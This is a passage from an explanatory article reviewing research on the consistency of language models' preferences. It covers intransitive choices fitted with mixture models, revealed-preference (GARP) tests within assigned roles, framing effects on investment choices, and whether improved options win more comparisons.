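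One of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, broke this rule by choosing to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Because some violations would occur by chance in a finite sample, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from a single noisy ranking, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and compared the average size of the violations in the simulations with that in the models' choices. All seven models had larger violations than chance would explain on all four tasks, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

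Some of these excesses were tiny, such as the 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The simulation approximates each item's score from its Borda count, so a difference that small could come from the method. The excesses on the moral task, between about 3 and 9 points, are much harder to explain that way.

### Fitting the mixture

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, which they call components. For each comparison, the language model first draws a component k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows that component's scores. The overall chance that item i beats item j is

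Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × (Bradley-Terry probability for component k)].

Five components have 254 free parameters in total, compared with 49 for a single Bradley-Terry model. The fitting method favors fewer components but can use all five.

The table gives the *effective* number of components, which accounts for their weights. Two equally common components count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge well.

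| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

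A mixture with so many free parameters could fit noise, so Chawla and colleagues also tested its predictions. They set aside all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, predicted the comparisons they had set aside, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without the coin tosses. It improved predictions most on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

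This is good evidence that the extra components capture something real on two tasks. On the other two, some components may be of little use. For example, OLMo 3 7B has an effective count of 4.86 on city populations, but the mixture brought little improvement on that task.

### Plural values or patchy knowledge?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's components on moral questions are different value systems, learned from millions of writers who disagreed. They found three components in human answers to the same dilemmas. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, favors sparing doctors, executives and people obeying the law. The single ranking they found for Gemma 4 31B resembles the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68. The two main components of Gemma 3 12B resemble neither of these human components,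 and one of them favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children.

The factual tasks make it harder to interpret components as values. A city has only one population, yet the models averaged 2.3 effective components on the two factual tasks, almost the same as the 2.4 on jokes and moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such patterns to "structured confusion" about particular items, and apply the idea of plural values only to the other tasks. But the statistical pattern is the same in both cases, so a model that is confused about how to compare an athlete with an executive could also produce several components without having several moral outlooks.

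The highest counts are the least reliable. When Chawla and colleagues generated artificial data with a known number of components, their method recovered up to four well but did worse with five. In one example with five, the recovered scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, and most of the error was in the less common components. The method also did poorly when the components were similar or when coin tosses decided most of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B's count of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher, or the method could be splitting some other irregularity into components.

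Components don't account for all the inconsistency, either. Gemma 4 31B has only one component on moral dilemmas, but its violations exceeded chance by 3.3 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B has almost four on the same task, but its violations exceeded chance by only 2.6 points. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task have a component count of 1.00, and all eight fail the test for a single noisy ranking. One possible reason is that a model gives the same answer to the same question nearly every time. If it nearly always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the shares for those three choices add up to almost 3, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

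Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise shared by related items, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. Their data have the same weakness as anonymous ratings, because each answer came from a separate request and the mixture draws a new component for each one. A stronger test would put several dilemmas in one conversation. If a model that protects the executive in the first dilemma also protects the doctor in the next more often than the mixture predicts for separate requests, the components would look more like points of view. Even then, the model might only be keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones.

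### Which contexts to hold fixed

Whether a language model counts as inconsistent depends on which differences between its answers we excuse. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes giving the model a role, such as weather forecaster or grocery shopper, and requiring consistency within that role. Contradictions between paraphrases of the same problem count as inconsistency, but contradictions between roles don't, because there is no clear reason why different people should agree.

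This matches Salant and Rubinstein's distinction between a frame and a condition that changes the outcome. A new role changes whose goals the model should serve, as a new client does for a matchmaker, while a paraphrase changes only the words. Someone still has to limit the roles, because if every purchase had its own role, no two purchases could conflict.

Under this rule, a hidden component doesn't excuse inconsistency, because nobody assigned it. If a model given the same role and question protects the old woman in one answer and the athlete in the next, a user who sees only one answer can't know which ranking produced it.

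Andrews proposes using GARP and the Afriat efficiency index to test models, and perhaps to train them by penalizing scores below 1. In a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews recommends richer tests, which are cheap to run on a model. Adding goods alone could make the test easier to pass, so the tester would also need many more purchases or carefully chosen budgets.

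Holding the role fixed doesn't guarantee consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models satisfied GARP substantially less often when assigned a specialized role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Even a model that always satisfied GARP could be pursuing a terrible goal.

Small differences in presentation can also affect comparisons without producing cycles. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly consistently. But moving an investment to a different place on the list, or adding a third that was clearly worse than one of the other two, could change how strongly a model favored an option. These effects usually left the order of the options unchanged and became visible only when two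 options were nearly tied. Investments described by numbers are probably easier to compare consistently than jokes or lives, which may be why Chawla and colleagues found so many more cycles.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues suggest that each scenario leads the model to infer a different guiding principle. If any scenario can have its own principle, this explanation fits every possible answer.

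Many of the differences also needn't be contradictions. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while in one of the scenarios a car must hit two people to save five. Another question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the scenario, the model plays a man called Peter who has to choose between two women. Andrews's rule wouldn't count a difference there as a contradiction, because the model has a new role.

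In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) avoid this problem by changing an option in a way that should improve it. They respond to a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which fitted utility functions to language models' choices and concluded that larger models have coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues argue that such representations are easy to obtain, and that a model's preferences should also predict its choices in new cases. If it chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B.

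They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and used another model to check the order. The models under test then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, swapping the order of the two options half the time. A set of seven versions passed against an alternative if the model never chose the statement less often as it became more desirable. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

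| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models, and the smallest did better with reasoning than the largest did without it. The test is strict, which lowers these figures somewhat, because losing one extra comparison out of 20 can be enough to fail. But a model can also pass without having any values. If it always chose whichever option came first, every version would win half its comparisons and the model would pass every time. If it chose at random but repeated its answer whenever it saw the same prompt, it would pass about 3 percent of the time. A high pass rate is therefore weaker evidence of coherent values than a low pass rate is of inconsistency. The failures are also hard to explain by context, because the alternative stayed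 the same and each option came first equally often.
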